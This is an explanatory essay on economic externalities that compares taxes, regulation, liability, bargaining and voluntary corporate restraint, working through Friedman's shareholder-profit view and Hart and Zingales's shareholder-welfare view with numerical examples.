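# Whether Governments or Firms Should Correct Large Social Externalities

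## What an externality is and the ways to correct one

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and that the activity's price does not reflect. Factory smoke is the standard harmful example, because the factory and its customers agree on a price while the people downwind pay for extra laundry. Economists have argued for a century about who should correct such harms. Governments can use taxes and rules, courts can make firms pay damages, and firms can voluntarily limit the harm they do. The question is harder when the harm is large, because a firm can then do more damage than it could pay for.

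The English economist Arthur Pigou described the basic case in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Person A sells a service to person B and incidentally helps or hurts other people, and nobody can charge them for the help or make A compensate them for the hurt. One of his examples was smoke in large towns, which damages buildings and vegetables and makes people spend more on washing, cleaning and artificial light. Others were rabbits that a landowner preserves as game and that overrun a neighbour's land, and motor cars that wear out public roads. He also gave examples of help, such as a lighthouse whose light reaches ships that pay no toll, but the dispute about firms is nearly all about harm.

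The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines an externality as a "direct, unintentional, and uncompensated" effect on someone else's well-being or profits. This definition appears in its guidelines for its own economists, in *Need for Regulatory Action and Evaluation of Policy Options* (2024), and comes from a textbook by Nathaniel Keohane and Sheila Olmstead. Only the effect has to be unintentional. People mow their lawns on purpose, for example, but not in order to annoy the neighbours. "Uncompensated" matters most here, because a firm that already pays for the harm it does has a reason to limit it.

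Some harms are not externalities. Someone who loses an auction is worse off than if they had won, but the price system has only moved the goods to the person willing to pay more. A worker who knowingly takes a dangerous job for a higher wage has accepted the risk. Pigou made a similar point about new machinery. It lowers prices, which hurts the owners of the old machines, but buyers gain what those owners lose. A firm that ruins a competitor by charging lower prices therefore harms it without creating an externality.

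### Why the firm chooses the harmful process

Pigou observed that industrialists generally care about the private return on an investment, the part that comes back to them, and not the social return, which also counts the effects on everyone else. Investors move money between trades until the last pound earns about the same in each. If private and social returns are equal, this also makes the country as rich as it can be. If a trade harms outsiders, its private return is higher than its social return, and investors keep putting money in after expanding the trade has stopped being worthwhile for society. For example, a firm will make one more tonne of something that earns it 1 and costs the neighbours 3.

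The same thing happens when a firm chooses how to produce. Suppose a plant can run either of two processes:

| | Firm's profit | Harm to outsiders | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty process | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Clean process | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The firm compares 100 with 70 and picks the dirty process, even though the clean one is better for society as a whole, by 70 to 20. This doesn't require malice, because whoever decides considers only the 30 the firm gains by staying dirty, not the 80 that outsiders lose.

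By this accounting, society is sometimes better off if the harm continues. Suppose an older plant is identical except that its clean process would earn only 10. The dirty process leaves society with 20 after subtracting its 80 of harm, while the clean one would leave it with 10, so the older plant should stay dirty. Whether it owes its neighbours compensation is a separate question about fairness. EPA takes a similar position in its guidance. An externality alone does not justify a regulation, and there must be some evidence that government action would leave people better off after counting its own costs.

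### Six ways to change the outcome

A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to outsiders. The state sets it in advance and must know the size of the harm, but not what it would cost the firm to avoid it. With a tax of 80 on the dirty process, the plant keeps 20 if it stays dirty and 70 if it changes, so it changes. Pigou pointed to the special taxes on alcohol and Britain's petrol duty, which went towards the roads that motorists wore out.

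Under a rule or standard, a regulator orders the plant to use a particular process, or caps its emissions and leaves the method to the firm. The regulator issues the order before the harm occurs, and to get it right must know both what the pollution does and what it would cost each plant to prevent it. According to EPA's *Regulatory and Non-Regulatory Approaches to Environmental Policy* (2024), orders to install specific equipment work best where emissions are expensive to measure, because an inspector can easily check for the equipment. However, these orders give the firm no reason to look for anything better.

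With tradable permits, the government fixes the total amount of pollution, sells or gives away permits that add up to that total, and lets firms trade them. The government must know how much pollution to allow overall, but trading determines which firms cut back. If the permits for the dirty process cost more than 30, running clean is cheaper for the plant. Permits also take effect before the harm occurs.

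Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. A court decides whether a firm must pay, usually because a victim has sued. Under strict liability, the court only has to establish the harm and who caused it. Under negligence, the firm pays only if it was careless, so the court must also decide how much care would have been reasonable. A plant that expects to pay 80 in damages has the same reason to limit its pollution beforehand as one that expects a tax of 80.

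The parties can also bargain. The neighbours could pay the firm between 30 and 80 to run clean, and both sides would gain. If the law instead gave the neighbours a right to clean air, the firm would have to buy their consent to pollute, and it would pay at most 30 for something they value at 80. The plant runs clean either way, but the law determines who pays, a point associated with the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). The people involved decide, before the harm or while it is going on, and no official needs to know any of the figures. The parties do need to know the damage, and EPA adds that rights must be clear and negotiation must cost little, which is more likely when only a few people are involved.

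Last, the firm can restrain itself. Its managers or shareholders choose the clean process in advance and give up the 30. They probably know their own costs better than any regulator does, but they also need an estimate of the harm their pollution does to other people and a reason to act on it. According to EPA's summary of the economics, firms are unlikely to join a voluntary programme that costs them more than it brings in, even when society would gain. EPA also cites theoretical work in which voluntary cuts come closer to what a mandatory standard would achieve when the threat of regulation is strong, so some apparent restraint may be an attempt to prevent regulation.

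### What decides between the tools

If everyone had full information, most of these tools would produce the same result. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Harvard law professor Steven Shavell identified four factors that make the choice between courts and regulators matter in practice: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what the system costs to run.

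The role of knowledge is the easiest to show with the two plants. Suppose the regulator knows that each does 80 of harm but cannot tell them apart. If it orders both to run clean, society gets 70 from the first and 10 from the older one, or 80 in all. With a tax of 80, the first plant runs clean and the older one pays the tax and keeps polluting, which gives 70 plus 20, or 90. The tax does better because each firm compares it with its own costs, which it knows. Strict liability has the same advantage, as Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, while rules and negligence both require an official to estimate the cost of precautions. The advantage shrinks if firms are much alike. If both plants were like the first, an order to run clean would work just as well.

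Rules also tend not to limit how much a firm produces. A factory with the required smoke scrubber still emits some smoke but pays nothing for it, so it has no reason to produce less. EPA notes that where a standard limits emissions per unit of output, total emissions grow as the industry grows. A tax or strict liability charges the firm for the remaining smoke as well.

Either victims or the state can be the better enforcer. Victims often know better than the state who is hurting them, which favours letting them sue. But they may not know about an odourless carcinogen, and then a government inspector is the better enforcer. Courts are cheap when accidents are rare, because nobody spends anything until one happens. They look expensive when industrial pollution continuously affects millions of people, each of whom has damages to prove.

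There is also disagreement about whether taxes or permits are better for very large harms. A tax fixes the price of polluting but leaves the amount uncertain, and a permit system does the reverse. EPA, following the economist Martin Weitzman, recommends fixing the amount when policymakers want to guard against very high damage, and in some circumstances the right amount may be zero. Shavell thinks this case for quantity limits depends on an unnecessary assumption, that the tax rate stays the same however much pollution there is. If the rate rises with the amount of pollution, which he says would usually be easy to arrange, the tax is again the better choice. That seems right in theory, but if the first mistake is catastrophic, a tax works only if someone has put a sensible price on the catastrophe beforehand.

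A government can also combine tools. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) analysed a case where the regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is and must set one standard for all, and where firms that cause harm might escape suit or be unable to pay. Regulation alone leads the safest firms to take too much care and the most dangerous too little, while liability alone leads all firms to take too little. Using both is usually best, because the standard sets a minimum and the threat of damages pushes the more dangerous firms beyond it. If that threat is too weak to push any firm beyond the minimum, regulation alone does just as well.

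### What counts as a large harm

Thomas Helbling observes in *What Are Externalities?* (2010), an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, that the side effects of economic decisions are sometimes tiny and become a problem when they are large. Their size should be judged against the firm's profit, its assets, and the reach of any one government.

Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer, in a study published in *Science* in 2023, multiplied the direct greenhouse gas emissions of roughly 15,000 listed companies by a social cost of carbon of $190, which is an estimate of the total damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Most of the emissions figures were themselves estimates, because the companies do not report them. The damage averaged about 44 percent of operating profit, but a few very heavy emitters pull that average up. The median was only 3.6 percent, according to a 2023 press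 release from the University of Mannheim, where Breuer works. Power companies that burn fossil fuels did damage worth around seven times their annual profits, according to The Hill's *Worst corporate polluters hide in regulatory darkness, study finds*. So the typical listed firm could pay for its direct emissions with little effect on its profits, while a coal-heavy utility could not pay out of its current profits and would have to raise prices, change how it generates power or close.

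Harm can also exceed everything the firm owns. The threat of damages then deters the firm much less, because it cannot lose more than its assets. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. This problem is most obvious for small firms, but Shavell notes that large firms' potential for harm is also frequently great relative to their assets.

A government may also have no reason to correct harm that falls outside its borders. Suppose that 10 of the plant's 80 of harm falls on its own country and 70 falls abroad. A government that counts only its own people sees a net gain of 90 from the dirty process and 70 from the clean one, so it has no reason to interfere. Inside a country, a higher level of government can step in, as US federal regulators do when pollution from one state affects people in another. Pigou thought that town planning needed "an authority of wider reach" than the individual builder.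 Countries often have no such authority above them.

### Four views on who should act

People can agree on all of this arithmetic and still disagree about who should act on it. Four positions cover most of the ground:

- Governments should set the rules and firms should pursue profit within them, the view of the economist Milton Friedman. If the plant ought to run clean, that is for the law to arrange.
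- Firms should act where governments do not. The managers can prevent 80 of harm for 30, and the law that would make them do it may never come.
- Courts and private bargaining should do most of the work, since the people affected know more than officials do.
- Government correction fails as markets do. Voters, officials and lobbies have interests of their own, and the cure may cost more than the 80.

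These views differ mainly over matters of fact. Friedman's position and the case for courts both assume that the law can make firms pay for the harm they cause, which is doubtful when the harm exceeds a firm's assets or nobody can trace it. All the views depend on how well governments tax and regulate, and the view that governments will fail depends on it most. Harm that crosses borders is a problem for any view that relies on a national legislature. The case for voluntary action depends on whether firms that put a price on their own harm then cause less of it, or whether the dirty process moves to a competitor.

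## The view that governments set the rules and firms pursue profit

Milton Friedman, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought that managers should earn as much as they can for a firm's owners, and that the law should deal with any harm to outsiders. People who quote him often leave out the part about the law. He first made the case in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) and argued it at more length in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), an essay for the New York Times Magazine. Steven Kaplan, who teaches finance at Chicago, called the essay "still wise" in comments on a fiftieth-anniversary collection from Chicago Booth, the university's business school.

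### Whose money the manager spends

Friedman starts by asking who has the responsibility, since only people can have responsibilities. A corporate executive is an employee of the owners, so he should run the business as they wish, which usually means making money. People who found a hospital, however, want it to treat patients, and its manager owes them that. Friedman objects only to spending other people's money on good causes, so an executive can still give away his own salary, and a sole owner can give up profit.

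Suppose no law applies to the plant from the earlier example and its manager runs it clean anyway. The 30 of profit he gives up must come from shareholders through lower returns, customers through higher prices or workers through lower wages. They could have spent that money on the neighbours themselves. If they would have done so, the manager has added nothing; otherwise, he is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds. In a democracy, elections, legislatures and courts control taxation, but the manager takes the place of all three and only the shareholders chose him. Friedman concluded that a manager who really did this would be a civil servant, and that the public should then choose him through politics.

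Others had used the same comparison approvingly. Bratton (2017), in *The Separation of Corporate Law and Social Welfare*, recounts that the lawyer Adolf Berle described the managers of the 1950s as a kind of civil servant outside the state. Berle found this reassuring because he thought regulators and public opinion kept managers under control.

The comparison with a tax isn't exact, because a shareholder who dislikes the policy can sell, but selling doesn't help much, since the share price falls as soon as investors expect lower profits. A better objection is that the neighbours didn't agree to the pollution either, and they lose 80 if the plant runs dirty. Friedman wrote in 1962 that a man who pollutes a stream is forcing others to exchange good water for bad. He concluded that government may have to step in, because the people downstream cannot avoid the exchange or get compensation on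 their own, but he did not think this gave a manager authority to spend the shareholders' money.

Friedman next argues that executives are not experts on social problems, since shareholders pick them for their ability to make, sell or finance a product. His main example is inflation. If a firm holds its prices down to help, its customers may spend the savings elsewhere, or the firm may produce less and cause shortages. Even an executive who knew the effect would not know how much his firm ought to contribute. The argument is convincing for inflation but less so for the firm's own smoke. The plant's manager knows better than anyone what it would cost to run clean, and somebody else can estimate the figure he lacks, the 80.

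Friedman also doubted that the manager could get away with it, since shareholders can fire him and customers can leave for a cheaper competitor. He therefore suspected that only a monopolist could afford to be generous for long (Smith, 2024, *The Intellectual History of Milton Friedman's Criticism of Corporate Social Responsibility*). He pointed out that nobody expects a corner grocery to sell food below cost to help the poor.

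### Law and ethical custom

Friedman put limits on the pursuit of profit. In 1970 he wrote that owners generally want the firm to make as much money as possible while conforming to the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". He also required firms to compete openly and freely, without deception or fraud. In 1962 he had written that everyone else has a duty "to establish a framework of law" in which people who pursue their own interest also serve the public's.

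It is unclear how much ethical custom adds to the law. One of Friedman's examples of a manager overstepping is spending more to reduce pollution than the law requires or the firm's interest justifies. So custom does not seem to require the plant to run cleanly, at least if most similar plants pollute. It more plausibly rules out lying and cheating. Friedman also says that owners will "generally" want to make as much money as possible. That qualification may matter more than custom, because it allows for owners who would rather have the clean process. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales later built a rival view on that possibility.

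Friedman expected government to correct externalities, which he called neighbourhood effects, but only after weighing the benefits of intervening against the drawbacks. Officials find it hard to identify who gains and who loses, so their corrections will impose new burdens on the wrong people. He also wanted every intervention to count as a loss of freedom, and a greater loss where government was already large.

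In *Free to Choose* (1980), Milton and Rose Friedman wrote that government has an important role in limiting pollution and that firms bear their full costs only if they have to pay for environmental damage. They preferred a charge on each unit of waste to orders to install particular equipment, which they thought encourage firms to spend money on winning over the regulator. The "right" amount of pollution, in their view, was the point at which cutting a bit more would cost as much as it gained, and they expected the government to adjust the charge as it learned. Economists who did not share the Friedmans' politics could agree with much of this. In *The Instruments for Environmental Policy* (1975), Oates and Baumol called the case for relying heavily on such charges very compelling, "at least in principle".

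### What the tax does to the manager's choice

The arithmetic is the strongest part of the case. The table shows a tax of 80 on the dirty process at both the original plant and the older one, whose clean process earns only 10.

| | Profit before tax | Tax | Profit after tax | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plant, dirty | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| First plant, clean | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
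| Older plant, dirty | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Older plant, clean | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two columns are identical. The tax payment cancels out for society, because the government gains what the firm loses, which leaves profit minus harm. After paying the tax, the firm also keeps profit minus harm. A manager who compares only after-tax profits therefore picks the better process for society at both plants, even without knowing about the neighbours.

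When the tax already equals the harm, a manager who also weighs the harm himself counts it twice, and can do worse for society than one who only pursues profit. Suppose the older plant's manager pays the tax of 80 on the dirty process and then subtracts another 80 for the harm. He values the dirty process at minus 60 and the clean one at 10, so he runs the clean one. Society gets 10 instead of the 20 it would have had from the dirty process.

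The legislature doesn't have to set the tax exactly right to get the best process at both plants. The first plant switches if the tax is above 30, and the older plant stays dirty as long as it is below 90, so any tax between 30 and 90 works. Getting the amount of production right takes more precision. If the tax is 40, customers pay too little for goods that do 80 of harm and buy too many of them. The Friedmans thought that consumers are ultimately responsible for pollution, because they buy the electricity whose generation makes the smoke, and that they should see the cost of that pollution in the prices they pay.

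### Why one objective

Michael Jensen, a financial economist at Harvard, gave another reason to give managers a single goal. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002), he argued that a manager with several objectives in effect has none, because nobody can maximise two things at once unless they always rise and fall together.

Suppose the plant's owners tell the manager to look after both profits and the neighbours. The dirty process is better for profits and the clean one is better for the neighbours, so he can justify either choice and the owners cannot show that he did badly. He could solve this by deciding how much profit to give up for each unit of harm he prevents, but then he would have a single objective again, and someone would have to choose the rate. A Pigouvian tax sets such a rate, and the legislature chooses it in public.

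Jensen thought managers should pay attention to all the groups a firm affects, such as workers, customers and neighbours, but settle conflicts between them by asking what raises the firm's value in the long run. Stakeholder theory instead holds that managers should balance these groups' interests. A manager following Jensen's advice would protect neighbours only to the extent that they could affect the firm's value, and Jensen left the remaining harm to government.

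His argument shows that managers need a single objective, but not that the objective should be profit. "Profit minus 1 for each unit of harm" is also a single objective. Profit is more practical because accountants already measure it and outsiders can check it, while a manager who estimates the harm his own firm causes has a reason to estimate low.

### When a price works better than a cap

The legislature could also cap the harm, and the manager would then maximise profit under the cap. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman worked out when each tool is better. The choice matters when the government is unsure what it would cost firms to clean up.

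Suppose a factory discharges 10 tonnes of waste a day into a river. Each of the first 4 tonnes does 5 of harm, and each tonne beyond that does 100 because the fish start to die. If cleaning is cheap, removing the first tonne costs the factory 2, the second 4, and so on up to 20 for the tenth. If it is expensive, every tonne costs 8 more. The factory knows which is true, while the government thinks both are equally likely.

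A tax of 17 a tonne would lead a factory with average cleaning costs to remove 6 tonnes, just enough to keep the river within its limit. The factory would remove 8 tonnes if cleaning is cheap but 4 if it is expensive, which would leave the river 2 tonnes over the limit. The table shows the sum of cleaning costs and harm, so lower totals are better.

| | Cheap to clean | Expensive to clean | Average |
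|---|---|---|---|
| Harm jumps after 4 tonnes: tax of 17 | 82 | 272 | 177 |
| Harm jumps after 4 tonnes: tax of 21 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Harm jumps after 4 tonnes: cap of 4 tonnes | 62 | 110 | 86 |
| Harm is 17 for every tonne: tax of 17 | 106 | 154 | 130 |
| Harm is 17 for every tonne: cap of 4 tonnes | 110 | 158 | 134 |

With the jump, the cap is much better. A tax of 21 protects the river whether cleaning is cheap or expensive, but if it is cheap, the factory removes all 10 tonnes, which costs a lot and brings little benefit. If every tonne does the same harm, the tax is slightly better, because the factory cleans more when cleaning is cheap and less when it is expensive.

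Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity, which holds approximately for small uncertainties, is

Δ = σ² (C″ + B″) / 2(C″)²

Here σ² measures how uncertain the government is about the cost of cleaning up one more unit. C″ is how quickly that cost rises as firms clean more, and B″, a negative number, is how quickly the benefit of cleaning one more unit falls. If the benefit changes faster than the cost, Δ is negative and a cap is better. Weitzman's example is the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer either tool, unless costs and harms tend to be high at the same time, which favours the cap.

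Prices do better when many firms with unrelated costs pollute, as the tax did with the two plants. Weitzman compared a tax with separate orders to each firm, but a cap with tradable permits has much the same advantage. He still thought a price could be a disastrous choice more often than a quantity could. If a rescue operation needs a certain number of flights, he wrote, it is better to order airlines to provide them than to name a price and hope enough planes turn up.

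A tax that rises with pollution, which Shavell recommended, would also solve the river problem. With a tax of 5 on each of the first 4 tonnes and 100 on each one after that, the factory would discharge exactly 4 tonnes in both cases. Weitzman acknowledged that governments could use such schedules but left them out because a single number is simpler to use. Letting firms save permits or borrow them from the future does not avoid the choice between a price and a quantity. In *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, Weitzman (2018) found that either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always did better in his model.

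### When the view holds as a theorem

Zingales, who also teaches finance at Chicago, closed the anniversary series in ProMarket, a publication of the university's Stigler Center. He restated Friedman's doctrine as a theorem: if three conditions hold, managers serve society best by considering only shareholder value.

- Firms compete, and take both prices and rules as given.
- There are no externalities, or the government corrects them perfectly.
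- Contracts can cover everything relevant that might happen, at no cost.

According to a summary by Princeton Economics, he added in a lecture the same year that people must care only about money. The result is a version of the first welfare theorem, which says that under ideal conditions a competitive market leaves no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

Contracts are never complete, so they cannot fully protect workers and suppliers from losses when a firm fails. Zingales thinks the doctrine still holds, provided managers do not exploit the gaps in contracts. Founders are free to set up cooperatives or give workers votes, but they nearly always choose a company in which only shareholders vote. He is more doubtful that governments correct externalities well, because voters have rejected carbon taxes that economists overwhelmingly support.

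He is most worried about the first condition, and the plant example shows why. Suppose the plant could get the tax of 80 repealed by spending 20 on lobbying. It would earn 70 by running clean and 80 by lobbying and running dirty, so a profit-maximising manager would lobby, without breaking any law. Society would get the dirty process's total of 20 less the 20 spent on lobbying, which leaves nothing.

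Zingales refuses to believe that Friedman would have approved of a firm that lobbied away rules protecting people's lives. He also knows of no attempt by Friedman to combine the doctrine with his colleague George Stigler's work on regulatory capture, the process by which an industry gains control of its regulator. But Friedman had been writing about capture for years. In 1962 he described how the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to protect the public from the railways, ended up protecting the railways from trucks. Smith quotes a paper in which Friedman says he has "no complaint" about businesses that profit from regulators in this way, if the public is foolish enough to let them. So he seems to have blamed whoever gave the agency its power, and his usual remedy was to take it away. That works for trucking, where he thought the agency should not exist, but not for the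 plant, where the tax has to exist and the firm has to refrain from interfering with it. A flat charge on each unit at least leaves officials fewer individual decisions for firms to influence.

This condition has also held less well over time. Berle could assume that large firms accepted the state's authority. Bratton writes that managers began to fight new regulation in the 1970s, as the political coalition behind a strong state broke up, and that the shareholder view of the company prevailed in the 1980s. Firms therefore took up Friedman's advice about profit as they became less willing to accept the rules as given. Zingales concludes that this advice suits small and medium-sized companies with no real influence over legislation, but that it can be extremely bad for society when very large ones follow it.

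### Where the rules are missing

Under this view, the manager should pollute if there is no tax, and society gets 20 when it could have had 70. A natural objection is that the justification for the view fails in the cases that matter most, because the rules it relies on don't exist.

Friedman expected the objection that pollution and poverty are too urgent to wait for politics. He replied that people who say this have failed to persuade most of their fellow citizens and want to get undemocratically what they could not get democratically. He made the same argument against activist shareholders, who he said were trying to make other shareholders contribute to social causes against their will. His essay appeared while Ralph Nader's consumer movement was campaigning to add three directors representing the public to the board of General Motors. Friedman admitted that his rule makes it harder for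 good people to do good. He thought this a small drawback compared with the benefit of making it hard for bad people to do harm, especially since people disagree about what counts as good.

His supporters can add that a manager who voluntarily cuts pollution cleans up only one plant, perhaps only until a competitor undercuts its prices, while a tax changes what is profitable for every plant in the industry. On this view, people pressing the manager to act would do more good by pressing the legislature.

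That reply is good if there is no rule because voters heard the case for a tax and rejected it. It is weaker if the legislature has not yet considered the question, or if the plant's lobbyists kept the tax off the agenda. Waiting also costs 50 a year in the example, if the figures are annual, and how much that matters depends on how large the harm is and whether anyone can undo it later. Telling people to persuade their fellow citizens does not help those whom the plant harms in another country, because they have no vote where the rules are made.

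## The view that firms should act where governments do not

Friedman's advice suits a plant that already pays for its smoke. When no law charges the plant, several economists and philosophers think its owners or managers should cut the harm without waiting for a law. The best-known version of this view comes from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they accept Friedman's premise that managers work for the shareholders, but they deny that shareholders want only money. People who own shares also buy electric cars and free-range chicken. If they would spend $100 of their own to prevent $120 of pollution, they would presumably like a company they own to do the same.

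### Harm that shareholders cannot undo

Friedman's answer was that the company should earn what it can and pay the money out, and shareholders who care about the neighbours can spend their dividends on them. Hart and Zingales agree that this works for charity, because a dollar does the same good whoever gives it. For pollution, it works only if shareholders can use the extra profit to undo the damage. The plant earns an extra 30 by running dirty, but its smoke does 80 of damage to buildings, vegetables and laundry. Shareholders probably can't repair that with 30, and it would have been cheaper not to make the smoke.

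Harm is non-separable when technology ties it to the profit. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont had to choose between releasing PFOA, a toxic substance, into the Ohio River and paying to incinerate it. It released the PFOA, which its shareholders could not easily remove afterwards. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, also cite the retailer Costco's use of antibiotics in raising chickens, which helps bacteria become resistant to the drugs. Shareholders could pool their money and pay a firm to change, but each would prefer to let the others pay. When the firm itself adopts the cleaner process, every shareholder automatically bears a share of the cost.

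Whether harm is separable depends partly on cost. In their reply to critics, printed with Chicago Booth's *Where Friedman was wrong*, Hart and Zingales describe the general case as one where undoing pollution costs more than curbing it. But if another plant could prevent the same 80 of damage for 20, the shareholders would do better to keep the extra 30 and pay the other plant. Greenhouse gases come closest to this second case, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, though someone has to check that the other plant emitted less.

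### When owners prefer the clean process

The 2017 paper models a shareholder who gives some weight, λ, to harm that falls on other people. If λ is 0 she cares only about money, and if it is 1 she counts the harm as fully as her own profit. When she votes on the plant, she values the dirty process at her share of 100 − 80λ and the clean one at her share of 70. The size of her holding drops out of the comparison, so she votes for the clean process if

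λ > lost profit / damage = 30 / 80 = 0.375

The plant therefore runs clean if more than half the votes belong to people who care about the neighbours at least three-eighths as much as about themselves. At the older plant, the clean process would reduce profit by 90 and prevent 80 of damage, so a shareholder would need a λ above 1.125 to vote for it. Nobody in the model has a λ that high, so the older plant doesn't adopt the clean process, and this is also the better result for society. Charity is the borderline case, because giving away 30 does 30 of good. Shareholders would need a λ above 1 to approve it, so they vote to keep the money, as Friedman said they should.

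The 2022 paper changes one assumption. In the earlier model, someone who owns 1 percent of the plant feels responsible for 1 percent of the damage. In the later model, she considers the whole effect on everyone else but still bears only 1 percent of the lost profit. If three equal owners each give up 10 to run the plant clean, the other two lose 20 between them, so each owner votes for it if λ × (80 − 20) is more than 10.

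| Number of equal owners | What each gives up | λ needed to vote clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.006 |

When a firm has many small owners, nearly any owner who cares at all about the neighbours votes for the clean process. Hart (2020) made the same point in a talk, using the example of a company that could spend $100 to produce $120 of environmental benefit. A small shareholder might lose a cent, so even a slight concern for others would decide how they vote.

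This result depends on what small shareholders feel responsible for. In 2017 Hart and Zingales tied responsibility to the size of the holding so that social concerns would not overwhelm profit for small shareholders. If that assumption is more realistic, owners will choose the clean process only if they care a good deal about strangers. When a vote costs only a cent, shareholders also have little reason to check whether the damage is really 80, and at the older plant a mistake about that would lead them to vote for the worse process.

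Some evidence suggests that shareholders do care about externalities. In 2021, 81 percent of DuPont's shareholders backed a proposal that it disclose how much plastic it releases into the environment, and 64 percent of ExxonMobil's asked it to report whether its lobbying fitted the Paris climate goals. But disclosures cost companies little, so these votes are weak evidence of how much profit shareholders would give up. Hart and Zingales also cite research finding that privately held companies curb pollution more than listed ones. This is better evidence, because owners who control a company can act on their concerns directly.

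Hart and Zingales attribute the difference to takeovers. Suppose everyone expects the plant to run clean, so it is worth 70. A bidder who cares only about money offers 85 and announces that he will later buy out any remaining shareholders at 75. Each shareholder knows that her decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible and takes the 85, even if she would have voted against the bid. The bidder then runs the plant dirty and gains 15. Nobody does the reverse, because someone who pays 100 for a dirty plant and cleans it up loses 30. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". It has weakened in the United States because courts have restricted such two-price offers and companies have adopted defences that in effect force a vote.

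Competition is less of an obstacle than it looks, at least in Hart and Zingales's model. If rivals push prices down until the plant would earn 20 running dirty and lose money running clean, its owners give up only 20 by closing it, so they need a λ above 0.25 instead of 0.375. The model leaves out workers and managers who want the plant to survive. Hart and Zingales also consider a single rival that would take over the market with a dirty process, but they leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would do anyway. *Morality of Markets*, a theoretical paper, traces the excuse that someone else would do the harm to suppliers who count all the harm in the market and not only their own. Whether the harm would actually move to a rival is a factual question that matters for any firm that puts its own price on harm.

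### Why not leave it to government

Hart and Zingales are "not that sanguine" about how efficiently politics works. They add that some duties, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into a rule, and that correcting global harms would require many governments to agree. Hart thinks a worldwide carbon tax is very far away.

A constitution can also stop a legislature from acting. The US Supreme Court has ruled that individuals have a right to own guns and that corporations have a right to support political campaigns. Walmart sold high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings, and Trinity Church, one of its shareholders, proposed that the board oversee sales of products that especially endanger public safety. Walmart kept the proposal off the ballot by arguing that deciding what to sell was ordinary business. This is the strongest of their examples because a right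 to own a gun limits what the state can ban but doesn't oblige a shop to stock anything, so Walmart could have acted where a legislature might not.

In *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole also start from the failures of governments. They see the demand for responsible firms as a response to problems that markets and governments have left uncorrected. Lobbies influence officials, and a government usually has no authority over what a multinational does outside its borders. Bénabou and Tirole distinguish three meanings of corporate responsibility. A firm might take a longer view because treating people well pays off eventually. It might do good on behalf of investors, customers and workers who are willing to pay for it. Or its managers might spend the firm's money on causes they like.

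Friedman's objection holds against managers who spend on their own causes. A firm that takes the long view is still maximising profit. The objection does not address a firm that acts for people who want it to. Such a firm is more like a purchasing agent, buying cleaner air for its investors because they would pay more to get it on their own. Bénabou and Tirole also discuss people's habit of avoiding information that would make them feel responsible. Hart and Zingales think such information is harder to avoid when someone puts the question to a vote.

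### When the firm knows more than anyone else

Kenneth Arrow, who shared the 1972 Nobel prize in economics, did much of the work on when competitive markets are efficient. In a 1973 passage quoted in *Kenneth Arrow, moral obligations, and public policies* (Cato and Lutz, 2018), he named two situations in which simply maximising profit is inefficient. One is pollution, where the firm doesn't pay all its costs. The other is when a seller knows much more than the buyer about a product, particularly about its safety. In both, he wanted firms to feel an obligation, "whether ethical, moral, or legal".

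Governments, like buyers, can be unaware that a product is unsafe. If a firm knows about a flaw that no outside inspector would find, a legislature won't know to tax or ban it, and a court can award damages only after someone has been hurt and has traced the injury to the product. For a while, only the firm can prevent the harm. Arrow's studies of hidden effort dealt with medicine, where a patient can't easily tell whether the doctor is trying hard. A contract therefore can't fully reward good care, and professional ethics have to provide some of the motivation.

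Arrow's *The Organization of Economic Activity* (1969) had already suggested that norms of this kind develop to compensate for market failures. If people could not trust each other's word, they would need expensive guarantees and would miss many deals that benefit both sides. He later pointed out that markets rely on some things not being for sale. The state pays judges and police, but property rights would collapse if these officials sold their decisions.

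Arrow did not expect businesses to develop such obligations on their own. He wrote that an obligation has to be part of a definite social institution to mean anything. That seems right for safety. A firm that admits to a flaw may lose sales to a rival that hides one, so each firm needs some assurance that the others will be honest too. A medical association can expel a doctor, but most industries have nothing comparable.

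A large firm can also put too little effort into avoiding failure, even when it hides nothing. *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation* (Magill, Quinzii and Rochet, 2015) gives the example of a desert town with a single seller of fresh produce, which spoils in the heat unless the seller pays for refrigeration. Suppose the seller earns 40 on a day when the food keeps, and the customers get 60 of benefit beyond what they pay. Better refrigeration costs 10 a day and raises the chance that the food keeps from 80 to 95 percent. The seller would gain only 6 (15 percent of 40), so it doesn't buy the refrigeration, even though the town as a whole would gain 15 (15 percent of 100), which is more than the cost. When the food spoils, the customers lose their 60 and nobody else gains it.

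In the full model the firm also employs enough people to affect wages, so its workers can lose from a failure too. A government could subsidise prevention, but Magill and colleagues doubt that a regulator would know which of a firm's internal expenses reduce the risk. Shareholders, customers and above all workers know more. Magill and colleagues propose that managers maximise the combined benefit to these groups, and that the firm issue tradable rights to its workers and customers, so that the market price of the rights shows how much each group gains.

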